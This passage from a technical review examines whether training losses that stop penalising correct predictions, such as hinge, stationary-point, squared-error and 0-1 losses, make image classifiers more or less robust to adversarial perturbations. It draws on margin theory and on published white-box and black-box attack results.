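Weight decay looks like a technical aid in the example above, but for a linear classifier it can be exactly equivalent to preparing for an attack. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagine an adversary who may move the training examples, provided the lengths of all the moves add up to at most $c$. They prove that the worst hinge loss this adversary can cause is the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights:

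$$\max_{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le c}\; \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i - \delta_i) + b)\bigr) \;=\; c\,\lVert w \rVert_2 + \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\bigr)$$

The result requires that no linear classifier separates the data. Any boundary then leaves at least one example on the wrong side, where its hinge loss is positive and rises as the example moves further from the boundary. Moving that example by $c$ in the worst direction adds $c\lVert w \rVert_2$ to the loss. No other use of the budget can add more, because the hinge loss never rises by more than $\lVert w \rVert_2$ per unit of movement. The same argument works for other norms. For L-infinity perturbations, the corresponding penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which ordinary weight decay does not use.

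If the data are separable, the zero-loss region breaks the equality between the worst-case and penalised losses. In the two-example classifier with $w = 10$ and $b = -6$, the boundary is at 0.6. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 can move the negative example to $x = 0.5$, where its output margin is still 1, so the worst-case hinge loss is zero. The penalised loss at the same weights is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. Training on the worst case would therefore stop with the boundary 0.6 from the negative example, while training with the penalty would continue until the boundary reached the midpoint.

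Xu and colleagues note that for separable data the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case. Separable data is the more relevant case for deep networks, which usually classify all or nearly all of their training data correctly. The theorem's adversary is also weaker than a real one, because it has to spread a single perturbation budget across the whole training set, while someone attacking a deployed classifier can use the full perturbation limit on every input.

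### How poor cross-entropy's margin can be

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, argue that cross-entropy can lead to a very poor boundary even for a linear classifier trained indefinitely. Their theorem concerns data that do not vary in some directions. If $\Delta_k$ is the constant value that every example has in the $k$-th such direction, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example is at most

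$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest possible distance, which a support vector machine would achieve. $B$ is the trained classifier's intercept after scaling the weights so that the closest outputs of the two classes differ by 2.

For instance, a training set might consist of a positive example at (11, 1) and a negative one at (9, 1). The second feature is always 1, so it carries no information. The best boundary is the vertical line through 10, at a distance of 1 from each example, but gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the weights (1, −5) and the intercept −5, up to a common scale. These classify both examples correctly, since $11 - 5 - 5 = 1$ and $9 - 5 - 5 = -1$. But the weight vector has a length of $\sqrt{26}$, so each example is only 0.196 from the boundary. The theorem gives the same figure for $\gamma = 1$, $B =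 -5$ and $\Delta = 1$. An attacker can change the classification of either example with about a fifth of the change the best boundary would require, mostly by altering a feature that never varied in training.

Nar and colleagues' proof uses Soudry and colleagues' theorem, so the two results are consistent. The theorem is for classifiers without an intercept, but it can be applied to classifiers with one by giving every example an extra input that always equals 1. Gradient descent then implicitly minimises $\lVert w \rVert^2 + b^2$, whereas a support vector machine minimises $\lVert w \rVert^2$ alone. In the example, the classifier has to subtract 10 from the first feature. The support vector machine does this entirely with the intercept, because $b$ does not add to the quantity it minimises. Under gradient descent $b^2$ does count, and the total is smaller when the intercept and the useless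 second feature contribute −5 each.

The size of the effect depends mainly on how far the data are from the origin. The distance is 0.02 for examples at (101, 1) and (99, 1), but the full 1 for examples at (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Nar and colleagues expect smaller margins when the data vary in fewer directions, because the sum in their bound then has more terms. But $B$ is not fixed. Changing the constant feature from 1 to 10 shrinks $B$ from −5 to about −0.1 and raises the distance to 0.71.

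None of this happens because cross-entropy keeps penalizing correct predictions. The second feature and the extra input are both 1 for every example, so each step of gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount, whatever the loss. If both weights start at zero, they stay equal, and no correct boundary with equal weights is more than 0.196 from both examples. The same limit applies to a hinge loss that stops early, and to a hinge loss with weight decay if the decay also applies to the intercept. Nar and colleagues acknowledge that poor margins are not unique to cross-entropy.

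They do show that the theorem's setting is realistic for the last layer of a network, whose inputs are the features computed by the earlier layers. In a network trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, these 84 features varied in only two dimensions under gradient descent with momentum. With Adam or batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values during training, 20 dimensions captured almost all the variation.

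Their remedy, differential training, applies the loss to differences between examples of opposite classes, and neither of its two versions ends the penalty once a prediction is correct. In the example above, the constant feature cancels, leaving a difference of (2, 0), and the weights point in the best direction. The linear version uses a logistic loss, which never reaches zero. For deep networks, this loss did not produce large distances in the input space, so Nar and colleagues switched to a squared error with a finite target, which they report made a network much harder to attack with PGD.

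### Why an output margin guarantees little in a deep network

A deep network's output, unlike a linear classifier's, changes at different rates in different places, so the output margin gives only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. By the Lipschitz bound, that distance is at least the margin divided by $L$, the fastest rate at which the gap between the true logit and any other can change. A network that satisfies a hinge loss with margin $\mu$ on every training example therefore keeps each example at least $\mu/L$ from the boundary. With $\mu = 1$, this guarantees a distance of at least 1 if $L$ is 1, but only 0.01 if $L$ is 100. Hinge loss sets a target margin, which cross-entropy does not, but neither loss limits $L$.

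Nar and colleagues' first attempt at differential training for deep networks probably failed because, as they point out, the loss can create a large margin between the features of the two classes without limiting how sharply the earlier layers react to the input.

Weight decay solved the hinge loss's problem in the linear case, but it is less effective here. In a network with one output and rectified linear (ReLU) units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero, $L$ is at most the product of the layers' weight norms. Weight decay limits the sum of the squares of these norms. If that sum is 100, the product can be at most 50 with two layers but as high as 100,000 with ten. The true $L$ may be far smaller than either figure, but a small penalty on the weights gives no useful guarantee about distance in a network of realistic depth.

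### Maximum margin without robustness

A deeper problem with extending the linear result to networks with a hidden layer is that their normalized margin, the smallest output margin relative to the size of the weights, does not equal the distance from the data to the decision boundary, as it does in a linear classifier. Continued training on cross-entropy tends to enlarge this margin, but the distance can shrink as the margin grows.

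*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives a simple case with $d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, half labelled positive and half negative. Each example lies on its own axis at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. Two networks, each with $d$ hidden ReLU units, classify all the examples with an output margin of exactly 1.

In the first network, each hidden unit responds to one example and has a threshold high enough that it does not respond to the others. To change the prediction, an attacker has to move an example by $\sqrt{d}/2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, that distance is 50. In the second network, the units have smaller weights and no threshold, so every example is at the point where all the other units begin to respond. If an attacker moves a positive example slightly towards all the negative ones,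 half the units in the network activate, and their small responses add up. A change of length $2\sqrt{2}$, about 2.8, is enough to change the prediction in any number of dimensions.

The squared weights and thresholds sum to about 20,000 in the first network and 10,000 in the second. The fragile network has the larger normalized margin.

Vardi and colleagues prove a more general result for two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained on two classes of reasonably equal size. The examples must be few enough and nearly at right angles to one another. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps drives the logistic loss to zero, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem. At every such point, a single small perturbation, added to the examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other, makes the network misclassify every training example.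 Yet there are robust networks that classify the same data correctly.

The theorem strictly limits the number of examples, but the effect seems to extend well beyond that limit. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, with as many as $d^{1.5}$ examples, or about 32,000. One small perturbation flipped every example at or near the minimum output margin, a group that included at least 92% of the examples. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 hidden units made almost no difference. Unlike random points, however, photographs of the same kind of object can be very similar, and the theorem's main condition excludes such similar pairs.

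The theorem also applies to a hinge loss with weight decay. When every output margin has reached 1 and training has settled, the pull of the weight decay must be balanced by the examples whose margin is exactly 1. Those are the conditions for a stationary point of the same maximum-margin problem. So the combination that produced the best boundary in the linear case leads to the same fragile networks as endless training on cross-entropy. Without weight decay, training on a hinge loss stops wherever the loss first reaches zero, and the theorem doesn't establish how robust the resulting network is.

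This result is consistent with the MNIST experiment, in which robustness improved as the normalized margin grew. The theorem compares the network at the end of training with the best network that exists, not with an earlier stage of the same run. A network can therefore become more robust throughout training and still end up far less robust than the best one.

Later theoretical work is consistent with this. *Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes the fragility to gradient descent tending to merge many separate, meaningful features into one that distinguishes the classes but is easy to disturb. The second network above shows how this can happen, since its small responses to many examples add up to one large effect.

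### Stopping at a distance in the input space

If output margins are a poor guide to distance, a loss could apply its stopping rule to distance itself. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* uses such a loss. The loss is zero for a correctly classified example that is at least a chosen distance $\gamma$ from the boundary. For a misclassified example, it is the distance to the boundary plus the $\gamma$ required on the correct side.

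The loss estimates this distance by treating the network as linear near the example:

$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma + \frac{z_j(x) - z_y(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x z_j(x) - \nabla_x z_y(x) \rVert_q}\right)$$

A network can't reduce this loss by scaling up its logits. In the two-example classifier with $w = 10$ and $b = -1$, where the ordinary hinge loss was zero, this loss is 0.9 for the negative example if $\gamma$ is 1. Training lowers $b$ to −10 and stops with the boundary midway between the examples. Like the hinge loss, this loss has a zero-loss region, but it protects the example because it measures the distance to the boundary. That protection extends only to a distance of $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.1$ the loss would have been zero at the original boundary.

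The estimate can be badly wrong in a deep network. Suppose the difference between two logits follows the curve $\tanh(50(x - 0.1))$, which is nearly flat except for a steep rise around 0.1. At $x = 0$ the difference is close to −1 and its slope is about 0.009. Dividing the size of the difference by the slope gives an estimated distance of about 110, but the true distance is 0.1. A loss that relied on this estimate would stop pushing the boundary away, and the small slope would also give a gradient-based attack little information about where the boundary is. To save computation, the paper's training procedure treats the denominator as a constant when it updates the weights. This reduces one risk, because the loss doesn't directly reward the network for flattening its gradients.

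The experiments applied the loss to the input and usually to several hidden layers. On ImageNet, FGSM with a limit of 0.1 left a cross-entropy network with 33% accuracy and a large-margin network with 44%. On MNIST, attacks generated from a separate cross-entropy network with the same limit left the cross-entropy network with 67% accuracy and the best large-margin network with 90%. Enforcing the distance at all layers worked better than enforcing it only at the input, which is surprising if only distance in the input space matters.

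These gains are sizeable, but gradient masking could explain some of them, since the only attacks were FGSM and its iterative version. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of stopping alone. The researchers found that mixing in some cross-entropy helped training, so correct examples probably kept some influence even beyond $\gamma$. Their hinge-loss baseline also included a small amount of cross-entropy.

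### The measurement that would settle it

The theory does not settle the disagreement for deep networks. Ending the penalty on correct predictions can leave the boundary too close to the data, but only from some starting points, and continuing it may lead to a boundary that is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbation. The distances still need to be measured in networks that differ only in their loss.

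Mickisch and colleagues tracked the distance between data and the decision boundary throughout training, but all their networks used cross-entropy, so their results don't show what happens when the penalty on correct predictions ends. On MNIST, they found that adversarial training kept test images nearly twice as far from the boundary as ordinary training did, so the architecture allows larger distances than ordinary training produces. They name the influence of the loss function as one of the most promising topics for future study.

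Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance to the decision boundary more thoroughly. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, so an image is close to the boundary across a large region of directions, not just a few. The training method affected these distances much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. But they compared ordinary and adversarial training, not different losses. Their search also relies on cross-entropy, so it might overestimate the distance in a network whose probabilities have saturated.

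Both methods give only an upper bound on the true distance, since a closer boundary point may exist. Mickisch and colleagues suggest adding formal verification, which proves that no input within a certain distance changes the prediction and so gives a lower bound.

A decisive experiment would train the same architecture from the same starting weights with cross-entropy, an error-only loss, and hinge losses with several margins. It would train each with and without weight decay, because the linear results suggest that decay matters more to the hinge loss than to cross-entropy. At several points during training, it would compute lower and upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary for test images that all the networks classify correctly. If the lower bounds for the hinge networks exceeded the upper bounds for the cross-entropy networks on most images, stopping would have made the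 networks less vulnerable. The reverse would mean it had made them more vulnerable, and overlapping bounds would be inconclusive. Verification becomes much harder as networks grow, so the first clear answer would probably come from small networks.

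## Accuracy under white-box attack

Attacking a network takes much less computation than verifying it, so most of the evidence about training losses consists of accuracies measured under attack. The clearest comparisons use networks trained only on unaltered images and attackers with access to the networks' gradients. Low accuracies in these tests are more trustworthy than high ones, because a high accuracy may only mean that the attack failed to find adversarial perturbations that exist.

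### Losses with a zero-loss region

*A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* reports the most recent direct test, which compared cross-entropy with the ordinary hinge loss, HEM and other losses on five image datasets, using three networks for each. The test used AutoAttack on 10,000 test images, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm (0.3 and 2 for MNIST). Robust accuracy was low for every loss.

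The paper doesn't report robust accuracy for each loss, but one of its detection scores sets a limit for HEM. A HEM network with 94.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 handled 5.9% of the attacked images correctly, meaning that it either accepted a correct classification or rejected a wrong one. It therefore correctly classified and accepted at most 5.9% of them, although it may have rejected a few more that it had classified correctly.

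Gradient masking is not a concern with accuracies this low. AutoAttack also doesn't depend on the training loss, so the hinge loss's zero gradient can't stop it.

In linear models, training with a hinge loss and weight decay finds the most robust boundary. The CIFAR networks were also trained with weight decay, but their robust accuracy was still low, which rules out a large protective effect at the usual perturbation limits.

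A small effect in either direction remains possible, because the accuracy of cross-entropy networks is already close to zero at these limits. Suppose a typical image is 1/255 from the decision boundary of a cross-entropy network and 2/255 from that of a hinge network. Fooling the hinge network would take a perturbation twice as large, but an attack with a limit of 8/255 would succeed against both. It would also succeed against both if the two distances were swapped.

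Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, applied a hinge loss to the softmax probabilities instead of the logits. For each example, their probabilistically compact (PC) loss adds up one error per wrong class:

$$L_{PC} = \sum_{j \neq y} \max(0,\; p_j - p_y + \xi)$$

The loss is zero when the true class's probability exceeds every other class's by at least $\xi$. In the four-logit example it leads by 0.61, so the loss is zero if $\xi$ is 0.5 and positive if $\xi$ is 0.9.

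Li and colleagues attacked networks trained with cross-entropy, gradually increasing the perturbations to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and recording the wrong class the network gave each image when it first misclassified it. On CIFAR-10, this was mostly the class the network had ranked second on the clean image. They concluded that training should widen the gap between the true class and the highest-ranked wrong classes.

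Their analysis implies a minimum size for any successful perturbation. If the true class's probability exceeds the next highest by $g$, the smallest change that closes the gap takes $g/2$ from the first probability and adds it to the second, which has length $g/\sqrt{2}$. If the probabilities have a Lipschitz constant $L$, the attacker must therefore move the input by at least $g/(\sqrt{2}L)$. The PC loss raised the average gap from 0.527 to 0.558 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.131 to 0.231 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. If $L$ were unchanged, the guaranteed minimum for an image with the average gap would grow by 6% on CIFAR-100 and 76% on Tiny ImageNet.

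But $L$ can change. Scaling up the logits also widens the gap without moving the boundary. Li and colleagues add "logit constraints" to limit the size of the logits, because a wide gap may still be easy to cross.

"Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints" reports significantly better robustness than cross-entropy under white-box and black-box attacks, with comparable clean accuracy. This is the most favourable direct result for ending the penalty on correct predictions, but the logit constraints may have contributed as much as the zero-loss region did. The attacker's choice of loss also matters, because an attack that tried to increase the probabilistically compact loss would get no gradient from any image that already met the margin.

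*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* tested a hinge-loss network on MNIST to see whether a margin at the output was enough. Its clean accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 99.4% for both cross-entropy and the paper's own loss, which stops penalizing correct predictions once their estimated distance from the decision boundary is large enough. Under attack, this distance-based loss outperformed common baselines by up to 21% on MNIST and 14% on CIFAR-10. The hinge network's results don't isolate the effect of ending the penalty, because its loss included a little cross-entropy.

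### Stationary-point losses

Losses with a finite target do not simply stop on correct examples, so they are only indirect evidence about ending the penalty.

Gao and colleagues report some of the largest gains. They compared cross-entropy with the stationary-point version of focal loss in four kinds of network. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD but starts from the unaltered image, and a PGD variant called UPGD. PGD took 40 steps of 1/255. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, for two of the networks:

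| Attack and limit | ResNet-18, cross-entropy | ResNet-18, stationary-point | DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | DenseNet-121, stationary-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (test images) | 76.2 | 76.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| FGSM, 0.007 | 70.5 | 90.6 | 50.4 | 82.2 |
| BIM, 8/255 | 12.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 54.9 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.1 | 51.0 | 0.9 | 33.8 |
| UPGD, 4/255 | 0.1 | 43.3 | 0.9 | 23.1 |

The 50-point gain without adversarial training is doubtful because the figures fail several basic checks. The stationary-point ResNet-18 was more accurate under FGSM than on clean test images, 90.6% against 76.1%. An attack can correct a mistake only by accident, so it shouldn't raise accuracy by 14.5 points. One possible explanation is that the attacked images came from the training set, on which these networks were 100% accurate. If so, the other robust accuracies would also be weak evidence of robustness on new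 images.

UPGD reduced accuracy more at 4/255 than PGD did at 8/255. Any perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so if both attacks used the same images, the ResNet-18's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 43.3%. PGD therefore overstated it by at least seven points. The same thing happened with all four stationary-point networks.

The 20-point difference between BIM and PGD is another warning sign, because the two attacks had the same limit and differ mainly in where they start. The gradient at the unaltered image, where BIM starts, may have been a poor guide. This would be expected if the attacks tried to increase the training loss, because that loss is flat at its target. The loss also rises on both sides of the target, so an attack could increase it by making a correct prediction more confident.

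A separate test on CIFAR-10 varied the number of PGD steps. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 47.8% with 10 steps to 39.7% with 50. At 16/255, it fell from 46.7% to 26.7%. Doubling the limit lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points under the ten-step attack, so that attack was clearly missing many adversarial examples within the larger limit. Gao and colleagues did not use a black-box attack that might have found more of them.

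The gains nearly disappeared on more realistic photographs. On Clothing-1M, which has 14 classes of clothing, the stationary-point networks had clean accuracies of 64% to 70%, but none exceeded 0.014% robust accuracy under UPGD at 4/255. On VOC2007, which has larger photographs with more complicated backgrounds, the highest robust accuracy was 1%. Gao and colleagues note that their loss works better on datasets that have fewer classes and on those where the network generalizes well. This may partly explain the drop, but CIFAR-10 has only four fewer classes than Clothing-1M.

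### Squared error

Saito and Roy trained DenseNets on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On all three datasets, networks trained with squared error applied after the softmax had clean accuracy within 0.2 points of those trained with cross-entropy. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at an L-infinity limit of 0.1, about three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The momentum iterative method (MIM) is a version of BIM that accumulates gradients from earlier steps.

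| Attack | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, squared error | MNIST, cross-entropy | MNIST, squared error | Fashion-MNIST, cross-entropy | Fashion-MNIST, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 22.5 | 36.2 |
| MIM | 4.1 | 50.9 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 21.1 |
| PGD | 4.1 | 60.8 | 0.8 | 89.6 | 2.9 | 31.5 |
| BIM | 4.2 | 24.0 | 1.5 | 49.0 | 3.7 | 17.6 |

On CIFAR-10, squared error's advantage was 57 points under PGD but only 20 under BIM. Both attacks had the same perturbation limit, so the squared-error network's true robust accuracy is at most 24.0%. BIM is normally no stronger than PGD, but here its steps were five times as large, which may have helped it leave regions where the gradient was useless.

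Saito and Roy also attacked the two networks differently, changing their attack software to use squared error against the networks trained with squared error. Squared error after a softmax is a poor attack loss because its gradient fades faster than cross-entropy's. With two classes and a probability of $\delta$ on the wrong one, the squared-error loss is $2\delta^2$. Its gradient with respect to the true logit is about $-4\delta^2$, while cross-entropy's is $-\delta$. At $\delta = 0.001$, the squared-error gradient is 250 times smaller, so numerical rounding becomes a problem much sooner.

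A targeted version of PGD, aimed at a randomly chosen class, succeeded on 44.1% of the CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 55.9%, lower than the 60.8% measured with untargeted PGD, even though the untargeted attack should have been easier.

Results from the Carlini-Wagner attack neither confirm nor refute the gain under PGD. On CIFAR-10, the attack left accuracy at 2.2% with cross-entropy and 3.9% with squared error. It has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should succeed almost every time, even against a robust network. A robust network would require larger perturbations, but Saito and Roy report accuracies for this attack without the perturbation sizes.

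An attack without a size limit is still useful as a check, because high accuracy means the attack is broken. Saito and Roy's second design outputs 128 numbers and uses squared error to compare them with a random code for each class. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, this network kept about 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whatever the setting. When Saito and Roy adapted the attack to the codes, the success rate of its targeted version rose from 36% to 87%.

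Saito and Roy also estimated an upper limit on how much a small change in input can change each convolutional layer's output. These limits were up to three times lower with squared error than with cross-entropy. The estimates don't depend on an attack, but the output margins may have shrunk just as much, which would offset any gain in robustness.

*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* offers some theoretical support for squared error. It studies the neural tangent kernel regime, where networks are so wide that training barely changes their individual weights, and proves that the resulting margin stays above a positive lower bound. That bound could be far smaller than 8/255. The paper also reports noticeably better robustness than cross-entropy in experiments.

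### Differential training

The differential training of Nar and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with differential training. For each pair of examples from opposite classes, their loss for deep networks is

$$L = \bigl(f(x) - f(x') - 1\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is an example of one class, $x'$ is an example of the other, and $f$ is the network's output before the bias.

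PGD needed only small perturbations to fool the network trained with cross-entropy, but large ones to fool the differentially trained network on most test images. The differentially trained network was also more robust to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its robust accuracy was almost the same on training and test images, so it had not simply memorised the correct labels for images close to its training examples.

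Two common causes of failed attacks are unlikely here. The first is a saturated softmax. The loss trains the network to separate the two classes' outputs by 1, so with the boundary in the middle, the outputs are around 0.5 and −0.5. If the output is treated as the difference between two logits, the confidence is about 0.62, which is far too low to saturate the softmax. The second is low confidence, which can spread a cross-entropy attack over many wrong classes, but this network has only one wrong class.

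Logit scale could even have favoured the cross-entropy network, since it was the one at risk of saturation, but it was still easier to fool.

The evidence still has gaps. A network's earlier layers can mask its gradients whatever the scale of its output, and Nar and colleagues did not check for this with a black-box attack. Their task was also much easier than distinguishing all ten classes.

Even if the gain is real, it doesn't support ending the penalty on correct predictions, because the loss also penalises pairs whose outputs are too far apart. Nar and colleagues attribute the larger margins partly to squared error, which they say tends to produce networks with a smaller Lipschitz constant. Training an ordinary squared-error network on the same two classes would help separate the effect of the target from the effect of pairing the examples.

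### How similar claims have fared

Guided complement entropy, which Chen, Liang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, call "adversarial defense for free", is a useful comparison because it never stops training on correct examples. Write $q_j = p_j/(1-p_y)$ for the share of the remaining probability that goes to wrong class $j$. The loss is

$$L_{GCE} = \frac{p_y^{\alpha}}{\log(K-1)} \sum_{j \neq y} q_j \log q_j$$

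The loss approaches its lowest value, −1, as the true class takes nearly all the probability and the wrong classes share the rest equally. The first factor grows with $p_y$, so the pressure to equalise the wrong classes' probabilities increases as the prediction becomes more certain. The main experiments used $\alpha = 1/3$.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 had a clean accuracy of 92.0% with cross-entropy and 92.8% with the new loss. Its robust accuracy, in percent, depended heavily on the attack:

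| Attack | Cross-entropy, limit 0.04 | New loss, limit 0.04 | New loss, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.76 | 41.22 | 11.81 |
| BIM | 0.25 | 19.59 | 1.97 |
| MIM | 0.00 | 15.44 | 12.69 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 5.91 | 1.66 |

At a limit of 0.04, the gain was 26 points under FGSM and six under PGD. MIM also fails the check on perturbation size, because accuracy under MIM fell by less than three points when the limit grew fivefold, to 51 of the 256 brightness levels. PGD found adversarial examples for most of the images on which MIM had failed.

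The loss may explain part of this, because when the wrong classes are equally likely, a cross-entropy attack is spread across all of them. Chen and colleagues didn't try PGD with the logit difference as the attack loss, so even the remaining six-point gain may be an overestimate. On other datasets, the gain under PGD at the same limit was 2.9 points for CIFAR-100 and 9.5 for Tiny ImageNet.

The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), has a finite target: it fixes a centre for each class in advance and trains the network to bring each example's features close to its class centre. In Gao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with this loss fell by nearly a third, from 36.0% under ten steps of PGD at 8/255 to 24.8% under fifty, so the ten-step result overstated the model's robustness.

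An attack designed for a particular defence can lower accuracy much further. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows this for a different defence, an ensemble of networks with a reported accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. The researchers first removed the sigmoid function from the end of each network and a logarithm from the step that merges their predictions, because both could cause numerical problems. They then replaced cross-entropy with the logit difference as the attack loss. Accuracy fell below 20%.

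Next, they aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and counted a success at any of the 100 steps, not only the last. That brought accuracy below 5%. Most of the drop came from changing the outputs and the loss that the attack used, which are also the parts of an evaluation that a new training loss is most likely to disrupt.

### The missing comparison

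In nearly all of these comparisons, the cross-entropy network's accuracy was already close to zero under the strongest attack and could barely fall further. A better attack would mainly lower the other network's accuracy and so could only shrink the measured gain, which makes each gain an upper limit on the real one. That limit is about 20 points for squared error on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.1. For the stationary-point loss, it is about 43 points at 4/255, if the attacked images were in fact test images.

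None of this is evidence that ending the penalty on correct predictions makes classifiers more vulnerable. On MNIST, the encouraging loss, whose training signal never fades, gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than cross-entropy did, but the experiment didn't test a loss that ends the penalty.

A useful white-box comparison could attack the networks needed for a decisive measurement of boundary distance, plus networks trained with HEM and with squared error applied directly to the logits. Squared error limits the size of the logits without ending the penalty on correct predictions. If the hinge and squared-error networks were equally robust and both were more robust than the cross-entropy network, the limit on the logits would be the likely reason. If the hinge network were less robust than the squared-error one, ending the penalty would be the likelier cause. The researchers would need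 to choose the learning rate and weight decay separately for each loss.

The perturbation limits should start well below 8/255, perhaps at 0.25/255, and rise until every network fails. The most informative figure would be the limit at which each network's robust accuracy drops to half its clean accuracy, because accuracy is not yet near zero there. The evaluation should run AutoAttack and a long targeted attack on the logit difference against every network.

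With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. A difference of two or three points would therefore be detectable if it also held up across several training runs with different starting weights.

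## Accuracy under black-box attack

An attack that uses only predicted labels can test whether a network's apparent robustness comes from the scale of its logits, because rescaling them never changes a label. Such attacks can still fail for other reasons. The most direct black-box evidence on ending the penalty on correct predictions comes from one research group, which trains networks on the 0-1 loss, a loss that counts only errors.

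### Attacking with labels alone

Boundary Attack, as *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (2025) describes it, starts from a heavily perturbed image that the network already gets wrong. It then shrinks the perturbation step by step while keeping the answer wrong. HopSkipJump, one of the attacks compared in *Back in Black* (2021), improves on this by estimating which way the decision boundary faces. It finds a point $x_t$ on the boundary, adds $B$ small random changes $\delta u_b$ to it, and asks for the label each time. Let $\phi$ be +1 when the label is wrong and −1 when it is right. The estimated direction out of the true class's region is then

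$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

The attack takes a step in this direction, searches back towards the original image until it meets the boundary again, and repeats. If all goes well, each round ends closer to the original.

The distance HopSkipJump reports is an upper bound, as with any attack. *Sign-OPT* (2019), which introduced a rival label-only attack, notes that HopSkipJump's direction estimate is noisy, so the attack succeeds quickly but may end with a larger perturbation than necessary. The estimate works best where the boundary looks nearly flat at the scale of the random changes. In a network whose units switch abruptly between two values, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, and the estimate may point in a poor direction near a corner.

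*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports an average L2 distance of 0.31 for HopSkipJump attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 2.08 for attacks on an adversarially trained one.

The target's logit scale doesn't affect transfer attacks either, but they are often weaker. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) tested a query attack called SignHunter on two adversarially trained networks from public challenges. The best transfer attacks had reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 63–64%, and SignHunter reduced it further. SignHunter also reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 91.47%, lower than any black-box attack submitted to the challenge had, using an average of 233 queries per successful attack.

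### Networks trained on the 0-1 loss

The 0-1 loss networks are small. They separate two classes and have one hidden layer of 20 nodes, each of which outputs +1 or −1:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}\bigl(w \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W^{\top}x + b) + b_0\bigr)$$

An image's classification can change only when the image crosses one of the 20 flat surfaces where a hidden node switches sign.

*On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020) describes how the researchers train the networks by stochastic coordinate descent, a search that needs no gradient. For CIFAR-10, each iteration draws 75% of each class and picks 128 of the weights that feed a node. It tries changing each weight by 0.17, finds the best threshold for each change, and keeps the change that removes the most errors. It does this for the output node and then for one hidden node chosen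 at random. After 1,000 iterations, the run returns the weights that made the fewest errors on the full training set. Different random starts give quite different networks, so the final classifier takes a majority vote over many runs.

*Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, by the same three researchers, used 100 runs to separate CIFAR-10's airplanes from its automobiles. On one image, HopSkipJump needed an L2 distance of 2.21 to fool the 0-1 network and 0.44 to fool a sigmoid network trained on cross-entropy. On four other images, the averages were 2.23 and 0.86. If these distances were typical, the 0-1 network would be about as hard to fool as the adversarially trained one above.

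The paper also tested a substitute-model attack, in which the attacker trains a separate network to imitate the target's labels and attacks that network instead. With a perturbation limit of 0.125, or 32 of the 256 brightness levels, the 0-1 network was still about 40% accurate, while the cross-entropy network's accuracy was close to zero.

The networks differ in much more than their loss, so these results support ending the penalty on correct predictions less strongly than they appear to. The 0-1 network also has step-like units, is trained without gradients, and combines 100 runs by vote. The query comparison covers five images, and the researchers cut the number of attack iterations. Ending the search early makes the measured distances larger, probably most of all for the network with the most irregular boundary.

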